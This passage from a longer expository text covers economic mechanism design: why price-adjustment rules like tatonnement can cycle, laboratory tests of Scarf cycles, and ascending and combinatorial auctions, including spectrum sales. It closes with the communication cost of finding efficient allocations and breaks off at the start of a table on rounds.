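Jordan also calculated how far a designer could compress the derivatives. If errors near equilibrium must shrink at a steady percentage rate, a rule for n relative prices needs at least n(n − 1)/2 numbers in addition to the excess demands. Ten goods have nine relative prices, so the rule needs 36 numbers instead of 81 derivatives. These numbers describe a rotation, which for three goods is a single angle. In Scarf's economy, with the third price fixed, excess demand near equilibrium points along the loop instead of towards its centre, so the angle is 90 degrees. A designer who knew this could rotate every price change by 90 degrees and move prices directly towards equilibrium, but finding the angle still requires knowing how demand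 responds to prices.

Saari (1985), in *Iterative Price Mechanisms*, showed that any price adjustment rule that works in rounds and uses only a finite amount of information about total excess demand fails to find an equilibrium in some economies, even with two goods. Giving such a rule more derivatives therefore does not solve the problem.

Newton's method can cycle even with an ordinary demand curve. Suppose excess demand is 1 at a price of 1 and −1 at a price of 2, with a slope of −1 at both points. Newton's method moves from 1 to 2 and then back to 1, forever. The curve can slope downwards everywhere and cross zero only once, at 1.5, as long as it is steeper in the middle. If it is nearly straight around 1 and 2, starting prices close to either one lead to the same cycle. Using second or third derivatives would stop this cycle, but the new rule can still fail because these derivatives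 describe the curve only near the prices the designer has tried.

These results do not rule out every search. In a two-good market, a designer who starts with one price that is too low and another that is too high can repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half that must contain an equilibrium. This always converges because the starting prices bracket an equilibrium. The theorems also concern rules that must work in every economy. A designer who knows that goods are gross substitutes, or how sharply buyers respond to prices, needs only excess demands. The theorems do not apply to checking a proposed equilibrium, which requires prices and quantities but no derivatives.

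### Cycles in the laboratory

Several groups of economists have tested whether real people produce Scarf's cycles. They mostly used a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell at any time and a trade occurs whenever two offers match. This setting differs a great deal from tatonnement because no designer sets the prices and people trade before markets clear.

Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium*, gave subjects scaled-up versions of Scarf's utilities and endowments. From one trading period to the next, average prices moved around the equilibrium in the direction tatonnement predicts, and they converged in versions of the economy where theory predicts convergence. Within a single period, prices followed the predicted path only weakly.

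Gillen, Hirota and colleagues (2018), in *Divergence and Convergence in Scarf Cycle Environments*, chose utilities and endowments for which theory predicts that prices will spiral outward from equilibrium, clockwise in one design and counterclockwise in the other. They ran six sessions at Caltech with 9 to 18 subjects each. The equilibrium prices were 40 and 20 units of the third good, which served as money. The average distance from equilibrium rose from 18 units at the start to 37 at the end. The distance tended to grow in all six sessions, but the trend was statistically significant within only two of them.

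Subjects in these sessions earned about 75 percent of the total available at equilibrium. Lack of time does not seem to explain the loss, since trades occurred in the last minute of only 35 percent of the periods. Gillen and colleagues found that price changes depended mainly on a good's own excess demand and less on other markets. Jordan proved that a rule close to this one cannot always be stable. Gillen and colleagues also mention simulations by Herbert Gintis in which a similar economy reaches equilibrium when traders know only their own private prices. Gintis conjectured that a public price creates the instability by coordinating everyone's responses.

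Goeree and Lindsay repeated the cycling experiment of Anderson and colleagues with six groups of 15 people, five of each of Scarf's three types. Endowments were reset at the start of every four-minute period. Each group played up to 15 paid periods, and equilibrium prices were again 40 and 20. Prices moved around the equilibrium in the predicted direction in 79 of 85 periods, and 77 percent of price changes had the same sign as the good's excess demand. In the last seven periods of each session, average prices were never close to equilibrium, defined as within 3.5 units for both goods. Prices showed no significant trend towards or away from equilibrium, as Scarf's model predicts.

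Whether tatonnement converges can depend as much on who owns what at the start as on what people want. Fukuda, Sato and colleagues (2020), in *Walrasian Dynamics with Endowment Changes*, tested an economy with two goods and two types of people, using an example by the mathematician David Gale. Both types want the goods in roughly fixed proportions. Tatonnement returns to the equilibrium under one set of endowments, but pushes the price towards zero or infinity under another with the same totals and practically the same equilibrium allocation.

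Each of the four sessions had twenty subjects, and the researchers switched the endowments partway through without saying when. Prices that had been moving away from equilibrium came back after the switch, and prices near equilibrium started to rise when the switch made the equilibrium unstable. But allocations in this market were more efficient under the endowments that made equilibrium unstable.

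### Submitting a whole demand schedule

Goeree and Lindsay then tried to stabilize Scarf's economy by changing the rules of trade. They show that prices in tatonnement still fail to settle if the designer changes them by a fixed amount instead of in proportion to excess demand, or only raises them, or only lowers them. Newton's method would work, but it needs derivatives. Asking for demands over many rounds also takes time and gives traders more chances to behave strategically.

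Their alternative collects all the information at once. Each trader submits a schedule of how much they want of the good they lack at each listed price. The computer fills the gaps between the listed prices, adds up the schedules and searches for prices at which all three markets clear. Everyone then trades at those prices. Cycles during the search would do the traders no harm, since it happens inside the computer, but the search method still matters because tatonnement applied to the submitted schedules would cycle just as before.

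The software requires that, in each trader's schedule, the amount of the good requested never rises with its price and the total spent on it does. These rules ensure that the markets clear at only one set of quantities. Suppose the owners of money receive more of good A. Under their schedules, they do so only at a lower price and pay less money in total. The owners of good B, who want money, then receive less of it and give up more B. The owners of A receive more B and give up less A. The supply of A therefore falls as the amount demanded rises, so the two can match at only one quantity. Under these restrictions, no schedule in Scarf's economy ever earns a trader more than an honest one, whatever the others submit.

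Another six groups of 15 used this market. Across all sessions, prices averaged 40.6 and 22.2 and showed no sign of cycling. Average prices were close to equilibrium in all but one session. But prices started near equilibrium, so they had little room to converge.

| | Double auction | Demand schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 95% |
| The same, after subtracting a minimum | 31% | 85% |
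| Share of earnings going to owners of A | 51% | 32% |
| Share going to owners of B | 21% | 36% |
| Share going to owners of money | 28% | 31% |

The second row is a fairer comparison than the first. Giving all the goods to one type of trader would produce 67 percent of the maximum earnings, so a score of 77 percent is only slightly better. Goeree and Lindsay weight every type's earnings equally because the three utilities are symmetric and the total corresponds to what the subjects earned. Pareto efficiency would be a weaker test because, in their model of the double auction, trade stops at a Pareto-efficient allocation even when bad prices have left some traders with goods they cannot use.

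The remedy works by collecting more information. Instead of giving one answer to a price list, each trader submits a schedule of answers for every price, including prices that will never occur. The computer can calculate any derivative from the schedules, so it has everything Newton's method needs. The two restrictions add the designer's prior knowledge that these traders want goods in fixed proportions. Without that knowledge, an honest schedule could still break the restrictions, for example if the trader spends less on a good when its price rises.

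The schedules in the experiment were short only because each trader cared about a single relative price. With ten goods that all affect one another, a trader would have to state demands for every combination of nine relative prices. Even with just ten possible values for each price, the schedule would have a billion lines.

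## Ascending auctions for indivisible goods

Under most of the price rules so far, people could buy any fraction of a good. Radio licences, houses and airport landing slots come only in whole units, so a small price change often has no effect on demand, and otherwise it moves an entire item from one buyer to another. This causes no problem with a single item. If two bidders value it at 5 and 3, any price between 3 and 5 clears the market. An English auction, which raises the price from zero until only one bidder is left, stops at 3. With several items, there may be no prices at which every bidder can have what they want and every item with a positive price is sold.

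An ascending auction extends the English auction to several items. It works like tatonnement, except that prices start low and never fall. The auction must end because bidders stop asking for items that cost more than they are worth. Whether the final allocation is efficient depends on which prices the designer raises and how bidders value combinations of items.

### Bidders who each want one item

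Suppose three bidders each want one of two items, a and b:

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder one | 5 | 3 |
| Bidder two | 4 | 4 |
| Bidder three | 2 | 3 |

When both prices are zero, bidder one wants a, bidder three wants b, and bidder two would take either. Only one bidder insists on each item, so neither looks scarce by itself, but three bidders want the two items. The designer therefore has to look at sets of items. Andersson's *Sets in Excess Demand in Ascending Auctions with Unit-Demand Bidders* defines a set as overdemanded if the number of bidders who want only items in the set exceeds the number of items in it. An overdemanded set is minimal if it contains no smaller overdemanded set.

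*Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986) describes an auction that raises the prices of all the items in a minimal overdemanded set and stops when no set is overdemanded. In the example, the only overdemanded set is {a, b}, so both prices rise at the same rate and no bidder's preference between the two items changes. When both prices reach 3, bidder three no longer gains from buying b and is willing to leave. Bidder one gets a and bidder two gets b, for a total value of 9, while the next best allocation gives 8.

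The overdemanded set has to be minimal because the designer cannot undo a price rise. Suppose three bidders all want a and none wants b. The pair is overdemanded because three bidders are competing for two items, but a is also overdemanded by itself. Raising both prices would leave b unsold at a positive price, even if a fourth bidder would have bought it for less.

If the auction always raises prices on a minimal overdemanded set, no price rises above its level in p*, the lowest prices that clear the market. Suppose the current prices are no higher than p*. Let S be the minimal overdemanded set, and let T be the items in S whose prices have already reached p*. The rest of S is not overdemanded by itself, so if T were not empty, more bidders would want something in T and nothing outside S than there are items in T. At p*, the items in T would cost the same as now, the rest of S would cost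 more, and nothing else would be cheaper. These bidders would then want only items in T, and there would be too few for all of them, so p* would not clear the market. T must therefore be empty, and the auction raises only prices that are still below p*.

Demange, Gale and Sotomayor also describe a simpler auction that can get arbitrarily close to the same prices. Bidders without an item take turns, and each can claim an item from its current holder by raising its price by a fixed increment.

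Bidders never state their values in these auctions. Bidder one would have given the same answers if a had been worth 50.

### Bundles and gross substitutes

Bidders often want more than one item. Kelso and Crawford studied this case in 1982 as a labour market, where a firm can hire several workers but each worker takes one job. Each firm makes offers to the group of workers it likes best at current salaries. A worker with several offers holds on to the best one and rejects the others, and a rejected firm must offer that worker a slightly higher salary to try again. The process ends when no worker rejects an offer. This is an ascending auction with firms as bidders and workers as items.

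Firms may not withdraw an offer that a worker is holding. Kelso and Crawford's gross substitutes condition ensures that a firm still wants that worker after others become more expensive, so the rule causes no trouble. Under gross substitutes, if a bundle is a bidder's best choice and the prices of some items then rise, some best choice at the new prices still includes every item from the old bundle whose price has not changed. *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes* (Gul and Stacchetti, 1999) shows that, for bidders who never mind having an extra item, this condition holds exactly when a bidder can improve on any bundle that is not a best choice by adding one item, dropping one item, or swapping one item for another.

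Gross substitutes holds for bidders who want only one item and for bidders who value each item separately, even if they can use only a limited number. It implies diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more value to a bundle than to a smaller bundle contained in it, but some preferences with diminishing returns violate gross substitutes.

*The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities* (Gul and Stacchetti, 2000) generalizes the rule for choosing which prices to raise. For each set of items, the designer finds the smallest number of them that each bidder needs to have a best bundle. The set's excess is the sum of these numbers over all bidders, minus the number of items in the set. The designer raises the prices of the items in the set with the largest excess, choosing the smallest such set if several are tied.

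In one example, bidder one values a at 8, b at 9 and the pair at 12, while bidder two values a at 6, b at 8 and the pair at 14.

| Price of a | Price of b | Bidder one's best choices | Bidder two's best choices | Excess of a | Excess of b | Excess of the pair | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | pair | pair | 1 | 1 | 2 | both |
| 3 | 3 | b or pair | pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | b |
| 3 | 4 | a, b or pair | pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | both |
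| 6 | 7 | a or b | b or pair | −1 | 0 | 0 | neither |

When a and b are both priced at 3, bidder two needs both items and bidder one needs b but not a, so only the price of b rises. When a costs 3 and b costs 4, bidder one needs one item, but either will do, and bidder two still needs both. The auction ends with bidder one buying a for 6 and bidder two buying b for 7. This allocation has a total value of 16, compared with 15 for the next best, which swaps the items.

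Under gross substitutes, when some prices rise, each bidder demands at least as many of the items whose prices stayed the same and no more of the items whose prices rose. Raising the price of item a therefore never makes a bidder drop item b, so the designer never has to lower the price of b to find a new buyer.

The number of rounds is also limited. If all values are whole numbers and prices rise in steps of 1, each round raises at least one price, and no price goes above the highest value that any bidder puts on all the items together. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of items multiplied by that value, which is 2 × 14 = 28 in the example, where the auction takes seven. With values in the millions, a designer would have to use larger steps and accept slightly inaccurate prices.

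The auction ends at the lowest prices that clear the market. These lowest prices exist because, under gross substitutes, taking the lower price of each item from two lists of clearing prices gives another clearing list. An item's lowest clearing price is how much a second copy would add to the total value, and its highest is how much the total would fall without the item. With the three bidders above, an extra copy of either item would let bidder three get b, raising the total from 9 to 12, so both lowest prices are 3. Without a, the total would fall to 4, and without b to 5, so the highest clearing prices are 5 for a and 4 for b.

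Kelso and Crawford's theorem implies that clearing prices always exist if every bidder has gross substitutes preferences. Gul and Stacchetti (1999) proved a converse: if even one bidder violates the condition, one can add bidders who each want a single item so that no clearing prices exist. Yang (2017), in *On the maximal domain theorem*, found that one claim in their proof was false and gave a different proof. Some markets with other preferences still have clearing prices. For example, if two items are for sale and two bidders want them only as a pair, at values of 3 and 2, any prices that add up to between 2 and 3 clear the market.

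### Items that are worth more together

Goods are complements when they are worth more together than separately, like licences for neighbouring regions. Suppose one bidder values the pair of a and b at 3 and either item alone at 0, while a second bidder wants only one item and values either at 2. The pair should go to the first bidder, for a total value of 3 instead of 2. To keep the second bidder out, each item must cost at least 2, so the pair must cost at least 4, which is more than the first bidder will pay.

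The pair bidder's preferences violate gross substitutes. At prices of 1 and 1, they want both items, but if the price of a rises to 2.5, they drop b as well, although its price has not changed. If the designer raises both prices together, the pair bidder leaves when each item costs 1.5. The single-item bidder then takes one item, and the other remains unsold at 1.5. Cutting its price to zero would bring the pair bidder back, and the two bidders would compete again.

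This is the same duality gap that appeared on the shared link when users needed all-or-nothing amounts of capacity. With item prices, the dual function (the bidders' best net benefits plus the value of the items at those prices) has a minimum of 3.5, at prices of 1.5 each, but the largest possible total value is 3. Reaching 3.5 would require splitting the items, which is impossible. The pair bidder would get half of the pair, worth 1.5, and the other bidder would get half of each item, which counts as one whole item worth 2. According to Gul and Stacchetti, Bikhchandani and Mamer proved that clearing prices exist exactly when allowing such fractions would not increase the largest possible total value.

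### Exposure in spectrum auctions

In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began selling radio licences by simultaneous ascending auction, a format that Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had proposed. Bidders can bid on any licence, the price of each licence rises while more than one bidder wants it, and all the licences close together. Dozens of spectrum sales have since used this format. A British sale of five mobile licences in 2000 raised more than 34 billion dollars. Each bidder could win only one licence, as in the auctions of Demange, Gale and Sotomayor. The revenue alone does not show whether the licences went to the bidders who valued them most.

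The American sales were harder because bidders could win many licences. Blumrosen and Nisan, in *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions*, cite clear evidence from 1997 that neighbouring licences were complements for American bidders, so theory does not guarantee that the FCC's auctions reach an equilibrium. Ausubel and Milgrom's 2001 slides, *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, note that bidders in these sales could not bid for one licence on condition of winning another. This creates the "exposure problem", the risk of winning only part of a combination and paying more for it than it is worth.

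Suppose the pair bidder holds the highest bids on a and b, at 1.5 each, and the single-item bidder then offers 1.6 for b. If the pair bidder stops, they owe 1.5 for an item that is useless to them. If they offer 1.7 and win, they pay 3.2 for a pair worth 3 and lose only 0.2, so it makes sense to continue. But the single-item bidder then offers more for a, and bidding continues until each item costs about 2. The pair bidder wins both and loses about 1. A pair bidder who foresees this may not bid at all, in which case the single-item bidder gets one item for almost nothing and the other is wasted.

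A Dutch sale of mobile spectrum in February 1998 suggests that such fears affect prices. Two of the 18 lots were each large enough for a new company to run a network, while a newcomer would have needed several of the small lots. The two large lots sold for more than twice as much per unit of bandwidth as any small lot. If newcomers had been equally willing to assemble small lots, their bids should have narrowed this difference. It is unclear how much of the gap came from exposure, because companies that already had networks may also have limited their bidding on the small lots to keep prices down.

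### Prices for whole bundles

Bidders avoid exposure if they can bid on the pair as a whole, in a "combinatorial" auction. The designer must then price bundles separately from the items in them. Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002), in *The package assignment model*, show how such prices arise from a linear program, which maximizes a sum subject to constraints that are also sums. The program for item prices treats each item as a divisible resource, which allows fractional allocations such as the half-pair above. Bikhchandani and Ostroy's approach has the designer choose among complete allocations instead. A mixture of allocations can be worth no more than the best one in it, so the gap disappears. The dual function becomes

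D(p) = Σ max [v_i(B) − p_i(B)] + R(p),

where p_i(B) is the price of bundle B to bidder i, each maximum is over all bundles, and R(p) is the largest revenue that the seller could get from any allocation at these prices.

Prices and an allocation are in equilibrium if, at those prices, every bidder gets their best bundle and no other allocation would give the seller more revenue. As in the first welfare theorem, such an equilibrium is efficient. Parkes (2004), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, notes that such prices always exist. For example, each bidder's price for each bundle can equal their value for it.

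In the example, the pair bidder could face prices of 2 for the pair and 0 for either item, and the single-item bidder a price of 2 for any bundle. The pair bidder buys the pair and gains 1, the other bidder would gain nothing by buying, and the seller gets 2, the most that any allocation would bring at these prices. The bidders' gains and the seller's revenue sum to 3, which equals the largest total value.

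Simpler kinds of prices fail here. If everyone faces the same bundle prices, each item must cost at least 2 to keep the single-item bidder from buying. The seller could then earn at least 4 by selling the items separately, which is more than the pair bidder will pay. Personal prices on single items also fail. The seller will prefer to sell a to the pair bidder only if that bidder's price for a is at least 2. The same is true of b, so the pair again costs at least 4.

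The number of prices grows very quickly. For 30 licences and 10 bidders, the designer would need:

| Kind of price | Number of prices |
|---|---|
| One price per licence | 30 |
| One price per licence and bidder | 300 |
| One price per bundle | 1,073,741,823 |
| One price per bundle and bidder | 10,737,418,230 |

Several auctions use bundle prices. In *iBundle* (Parkes, 1999), bidders bid on the bundles they like best at current prices, and they can specify that they want at most one of them. The designer provisionally accepts the combination of bids that raises the most money. When a bidder wins nothing, the prices of the bundles they bid on rise by a small step. In the example, the two bidders keep outbidding each other until the price reaches 2, when the single-item bidder gains nothing by bidding higher. The pair bidder then wins the pair for about 2. Parkes and Ungar proved in *Iterative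 Combinatorial Auctions* that iBundle finds the best allocation if bidders always ask for their best bundles at current prices. Their proof treats the provisional allocation and the prices as solutions to a linear program and its dual, and the auction brings the values of the two solutions together.

*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2002) describes a proxy auction in which each bidder tells a program what the bundles are worth. The program bids on the most profitable bundle and raises its bid only when it is losing. The outcome is in the core, meaning no group of bidders could make a deal with the seller that would leave all of them better off. When goods are substitutes, honest reports form a Nash equilibrium, and the outcome matches that of the Vickrey auction.

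In an example from Parkes, bidder one values item a at 30, bidder two values item b at 40, and bidder three values the pair at 40 and b alone at 20. Giving a to bidder one and b to bidder two is worth 70, but bidder three would pay up to 40 for the pair, so for the outcome to be in the core the other two must pay at least 40 between them. In the proxy auction they pay about 20 each, because both raise their bids whenever bidder three is ahead. If they bid in person, each would prefer that the other raise. If both hold back too long, bidder three wins the pair and the total value is 40 instead of 70. Package bidding therefore protects large bidders from exposure but gives small bidders a coordination problem.

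Blumrosen and Nisan prove that an auction that uses only item prices and never lowers them cannot always find the best allocation. This holds even if bidders are honest and the designer, with unlimited computing power, can work out the allocation from all their answers instead of relying on prices that clear the market. The pair bidder in our example shows why. If this bidder would pay more than 1 for a alone, it would be better to give them a and give b to the other bidder. To find out, the designer must offer a for about 1 while b costs about 2. If the bidder does not ask for a alone, it is worth at most 1 to them. The same test for b needs the opposite prices, and prices that never fall cannot do both. An item-price auction that can also lower its prices can find the best allocation.

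Blumrosen and Nisan also show that, with m items, ascending auctions that use item prices or offer all bidders the same prices cannot guarantee more than a fraction 4/√m of the largest total value. This limit is 40 percent for 100 items and 10 percent for 1,600, but for 16 items or fewer the formula gives 100 percent or more and so rules nothing out. These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary auction may do much better.

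The auctions that avoid this loss require a lot of work from bidders. Parkes points out that an airline may have to work out a new schedule to value even one combination of landing slots. Prices help by directing bidders to the few bundles worth examining. Many spectrum sales now use a compromise, the combinatorial clock auction, in which item prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply and bidders then submit sealed bids for packages. *Adaptive Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions* explains that this format still depends on the opening phase to discover useful prices, and that item prices can limit the efficiency of the allocation in that phase.

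## How many bits, queries and rounds it takes to find an efficient allocation

An auction with a separate price for every bundle can reach an efficient allocation even when items are complements, but with 30 licences it needs more than a billion prices. If agents may have any values for bundles, a designer can't avoid most of this communication by asking better questions or by not using prices, even when everyone answers honestly. A designer who already knows something about the values, or who will accept less than the best total value, can use much less communication.

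### When finding costs about as much as confirming

The example of the two managers searching for workers with a common language shows that finding an efficient allocation can take exponentially more communication than confirming one, but the gap is never larger than exponential. If 20 bits are enough to confirm an efficient allocation, ten agents can find one by each answering yes or no to every possible 20-bit message, which takes at most about ten million answers.

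In some problems, the amounts of communication needed to confirm an outcome and to find one are relatively close. Segal's example is matching F firms with W workers so that no firm and group of workers would rather deal with each other than keep their current partners. Confirming such a matching takes about F × W bits, because the message must indicate which side would refuse in each unmatched pair. If firms regard workers as substitutes, an old procedure finds a matching by having workers apply to firms. Each firm holds on to the applicants it likes best, and rejected workers apply elsewhere. For 100 firms and 1,000 workers, confirming a matching takes about 100,000 bits and finding one takes at most 5 million. Describing one firm's ranking of all possible groups of workers would take so many bits that the number has more than 300 digits.

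The two costs can also be close because confirming is already as laborious as a full report. This happens with bundles of items.

### Every bundle needs a price

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, consider two agents who divide L indivisible items and may have any values for bundles, as long as adding items never lowers a bundle's value. They prove that a mechanism that always finds an efficient allocation must communicate at least 2^L − 1 real numbers, one for each nonempty bundle. That is 1,023 numbers for 10 items and 1,073,741,823 for 30. A complete description of one agent's values takes the same number, so no mechanism can communicate fewer real numbers than one in which one agent reports its value for every bundle and the other chooses the split.

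The proof gives every possible agent one a matching opponent. If agent one values a bundle S at v(S), the opponent values it at

w(S) = v(all items) − v(all items except S).

The opponent's value for a bundle is what agent one would lose by giving up that bundle if it held all the items, so every allocation has the same total value. Suppose agent one values item a at 2, item b at 3 and the pair at 7. The opponent then values a at 4, b at 5 and the pair at 7, and all four ways of dividing the items have a total value of 7.

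Now take a slightly different agent one, who values b at 4 instead of 3. The matching opponent values a at 3 instead of 4. If one message could confirm the same allocation for both of these pairs of agents, then by the crossing condition it would also confirm that allocation when the opponents swap places. The table shows the total value in each case:

| Agent one | Opponent | One gets both | One gets a | One gets b | One gets nothing |
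|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Changed | Changed | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Original | Changed | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Changed | Original | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Giving b to agent one is the only efficient allocation in the last row and the only inefficient one in the row above. No allocation is efficient in both rows, so the two versions of agent one need different messages. The same is true of any two valuations that differ on some bundle, so there must be at least as many messages as valuations.

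Nisan and Segal also show that, as with divisible goods, these messages determine prices even if the mechanism never uses prices explicitly. The extra price of each alternative to the chosen allocation is the largest gain the agent could get from switching to it, under any valuation consistent with the agent's messages so far. At these prices, the agent does not want to switch. When an agent faces a matching opponent, the price of each bundle must equal its value, so the prices reveal the whole valuation.

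The same argument explains the count of (N − 1)(K − 1) numbers given earlier for N agents and K allocations. Whatever values N − 1 agents have, the last agent's values can be chosen so that every allocation has the same total value. Only differences between allocations matter, so each of the N − 1 agents has K − 1 free numbers. These agents can report their values and let the last agent choose, so finding an efficient allocation takes no more real numbers than confirming one. With two agents and L items, K is 2^L and the formula gives 2^L − 1 again. With three agents and ten items it gives 118,096, but this count allows for agents who care about what the others receive. If they care only about their own bundles, two full reports, or 2,046 numbers, are enough. Nisan and Segal left open the exact minimum for more than two such agents.

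### Accepting less than the best total

With N agents, selling all the items together to the agent who values them most guarantees at least 1/N of the largest total value, or half when there are two agents. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing more than half with two agents takes at least as many bits as there are ways to split the items equally between them.

In the difficult cases, both agents value a bundle at 0 if it has fewer than half the items and at 1 if it has more than half. A bundle with exactly half the items is worth either 0 or 1, and only the agent knows which. The best total is 2 if some equal split gives both agents a bundle they value, and 1 otherwise. A mechanism that always achieves more than half of the best total must therefore find such a split whenever one exists. Four items can be split equally between the two agents in six ways, so an agent can have 2⁶ = 64 valuations.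 Each valuation has a matching opponent and needs its own message, which takes 6 bits.

The table shows how these minimums grow. The last column uses Nisan and Segal's typist, who enters 200 characters of 8 bits each minute:

| Items | Numbers for full efficiency | Bits to guarantee more than half | Typing time for those bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 252 | 9 seconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 155,117,520 | 67 days |
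| 40 | 1,099,511,627,775 | 137,846,528,820 | 164 years |

With N agents and L items, guaranteeing more than 1/N of the best total value takes a number of bits that grows roughly as e^(L/2N²), which is enormous when L is much larger than N². When there are many agents, a simple procedure can improve on 1/N. Each remaining agent names the bundle with the highest value divided by the square root of its size, and the agent with the highest ratio takes that bundle and leaves. This guarantees 1/√L of the best total value, or 10 percent for 100 items.

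These are worst-case results, but for some joint probability distributions of values, getting more than 1/N of the maximum total value on average also takes exponentially many bits. Nisan and Segal do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

### What it helps to know in advance

Knowing in advance that the items are identical greatly reduces the information needed. Agents then care only about how many items they get, so full efficiency with L items takes L numbers instead of 2^L − 1. An approximately efficient allocation takes far less. Suppose two agents divide a million identical items, and each values the whole lot at 1. Each agent rounds their values to the nearest twentieth and reports the 20 quantities at which the rounded value goes up. Each quantity takes about 20 bits, so the two reports take about 800 bits together. Rounding loses at most 0.1, and the best total is at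 least 1, so the result is worth at least 90 percent of the best. Getting to within one part in four million of the best total takes at least 999,999 bits.

Even when agents' values are submodular, meaning they show diminishing returns, finding a fully efficient allocation of 30 items still requires communicating at least 155 million numbers. Guaranteeing half the maximum total value takes only one number per agent per item. The designer offers the items one at a time and gives each to the agent for whom it adds the most value.

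Two wider classes of values appear often in this research. Values are subadditive if a bundle is never worth more than its parts added together. They are XOS if the agent has several lists of item values and uses whichever list gives the bundle the highest sum, like a firm choosing the best of several projects. XOS values are always subadditive, and submodular values are always XOS. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, summarize the best possible guarantees with polynomial communication, meaning that the number of bits grows as a fixed power of the numbers of agents and items instead of exponentially. Expressed as shares of the largest total value, and with gross substitutes added, they are:

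| Known about the values | Share that polynomial communication can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1/√L |
| Subadditive | 50% |
| XOS | 63% |
| Submodular | at least 63%, at most 82% |
| Gross substitutes | 100%, apart from rounding |

Ascending auctions find the right item prices under gross substitutes, but they are slow when high accuracy is required. With ten bidders for one item worth between 1 and 2, an auction that raises the price by 0.001 at a time may need 10,000 bits, while sealed reports of the bidders' values to the same accuracy would take about 100. Nisan and Segal describe a procedure for many items that also avoids this slowdown. The designer proposes a price for each item and a target gain for each agent, and asks the agents for any bundle that would beat their target. A standard algorithm uses each such bundle to rule out a large part of the remaining candidate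 prices and targets. The number of steps grows with the number of digits of accuracy, so each extra digit adds a fixed amount of work instead of multiplying it by ten.

### Simple bidders who make the problem harder

A "single-minded" bidder wants one particular bundle and can report it and its value in one short message. Even so, Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang prove that adding such bidders lowers the best possible guarantee. With many bidders, it falls from one half to one third for subadditive values and from 63 percent to one half for XOS values.

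In one example with XOS values, 24 items form a grid of four rows and six columns. Each of four XOS bidders wants items from a different row, and each of six single-minded bidders wants one whole column. Any pair of items on an XOS bidder's long private list satisfies that bidder, and the only pair on all four lists is the one in columns 5 and 6. The efficient allocation gives those two columns to the XOS bidders and the other four to the single-minded bidders. If the designer instead satisfies the XOS bidders with pairs that do not line up, their items may come from all six columns, leaving the single-minded bidders with nothing. The XOS bidders never compete with each other for items, but the problem is hard because their pairs must line up to leave whole columns for the single-minded bidders. In large grids, finding the common columns takes exponentially many bits, and missing them loses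 about half the total value.

For subadditive values, the best guarantee comes from a crude method. The designer computes one allocation for the simple bidders alone and another for the subadditive bidders alone, then uses the better one. In the worst case, the simple bidders could contribute one third of the best total and the subadditive bidders two thirds. The designer can achieve only half of the subadditive bidders' part, so each allocation is worth one third of the best total.

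### Prices compared with other questions

Announcing prices is always the way to confirm an efficient allocation with the least communication. *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries* (Nisan and Segal, 2004) shows that finding one with demand queries, which ask agents for their best bundle at given prices, can take an extremely large amount of communication.

Their example again has two agents who value a bundle at 1 if it contains enough items and at 0 otherwise, with private opinions about the equal splits. This time the designer knows that each agent approves of more than half of the equal splits, so there must be at least one that both approve of. A total value of 2 is therefore always possible, and the designer only has to find such a split.

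The designer can do this by asking for counts. Suppose there are four items, and we name each split by the pair that agent one receives. Agent one approves of ab, ac, bd and cd, while agent two approves of ac, ad, bc and bd. The designer divides the list in two, asks how many splits in each half each agent approves of, and keeps a half in which the approvals outnumber the splits:

| Splits in the half kept | Agent one approves | Agent two approves | Approvals | Splits |
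|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab, ac, ad | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| ac, ad | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ac | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the half contains more approvals than splits, at least one of its splits has two approvals. When there are k possible equal splits, the search takes at most 4(log₂ k)² bits, which is about 5,500 bits for 40 items. A better procedure needs about 200.

At any prices, a demand query returns one bundle, not a count of the splits an agent approves of, so the designer learns about splits nearly one at a time. Suppose an adversary chooses the agents' opinions as the search proceeds, keeping them consistent with earlier answers. Whenever one agent names an equal split, the adversary decides that the other dislikes it, so each query removes at most one split from one agent's list. Until the designer has made about k/2 queries, where k is the number of equal splits, both agents can still approve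 of more than half the splits, yet none named so far suits both. For 40 items, this means nearly 69 billion queries. The bound holds even if prices differ for each agent and bundle, and even if the designer can ask agents directly for the value of a bundle.

Randomness can sometimes reduce the average number of demand queries needed. If two agents each approve of at least two thirds of the splits, at least a third suit both, so a designer who proposes splits at random needs at most three attempts on average. The worst case still takes at least k/3 queries.

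The gap arises because the designer has unusual advance knowledge about the values, which price queries cannot make use of. *On the computational power of demand queries* finds that when nothing is known about the values, polynomially many demand queries approximate the best allocation about as well as any polynomial amount of communication can, while weaker kinds of query do worse. Nisan and Segal left open whether some richer kind of query works well for every class of values.

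### Rounds as a separate cost

A mechanism can also be impractical because it takes too many rounds, even if the messages are short. *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) measures how much efficiency is lost when there are few rounds. In its simplest problem, n bidders each want one of n items, and each has a private list of acceptable ones. In every round, all bidders write short messages on a public board. The aim is to give as many bidders as possible an item from their list.

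With one round, bidders cannot know which of their items others also want, so if a rule tells each to name the first item on their list, they may all name the same one. If a million bidders each send 20 bits, which is enough to name one item, no rule without randomness can guarantee more than about 1 in 4,000 of the possible matches. Naming a random item from the list achieves roughly 1 in 1,000, and no other use of short simultaneous messages does much better.

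More rounds help quickly. With k rounds, Dobzinski and colleagues can match about 1/n^(1/(k+1)) of the maximum number of bidders. For a million bidders, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Rounds | Share of the possible matches |
|---|---|
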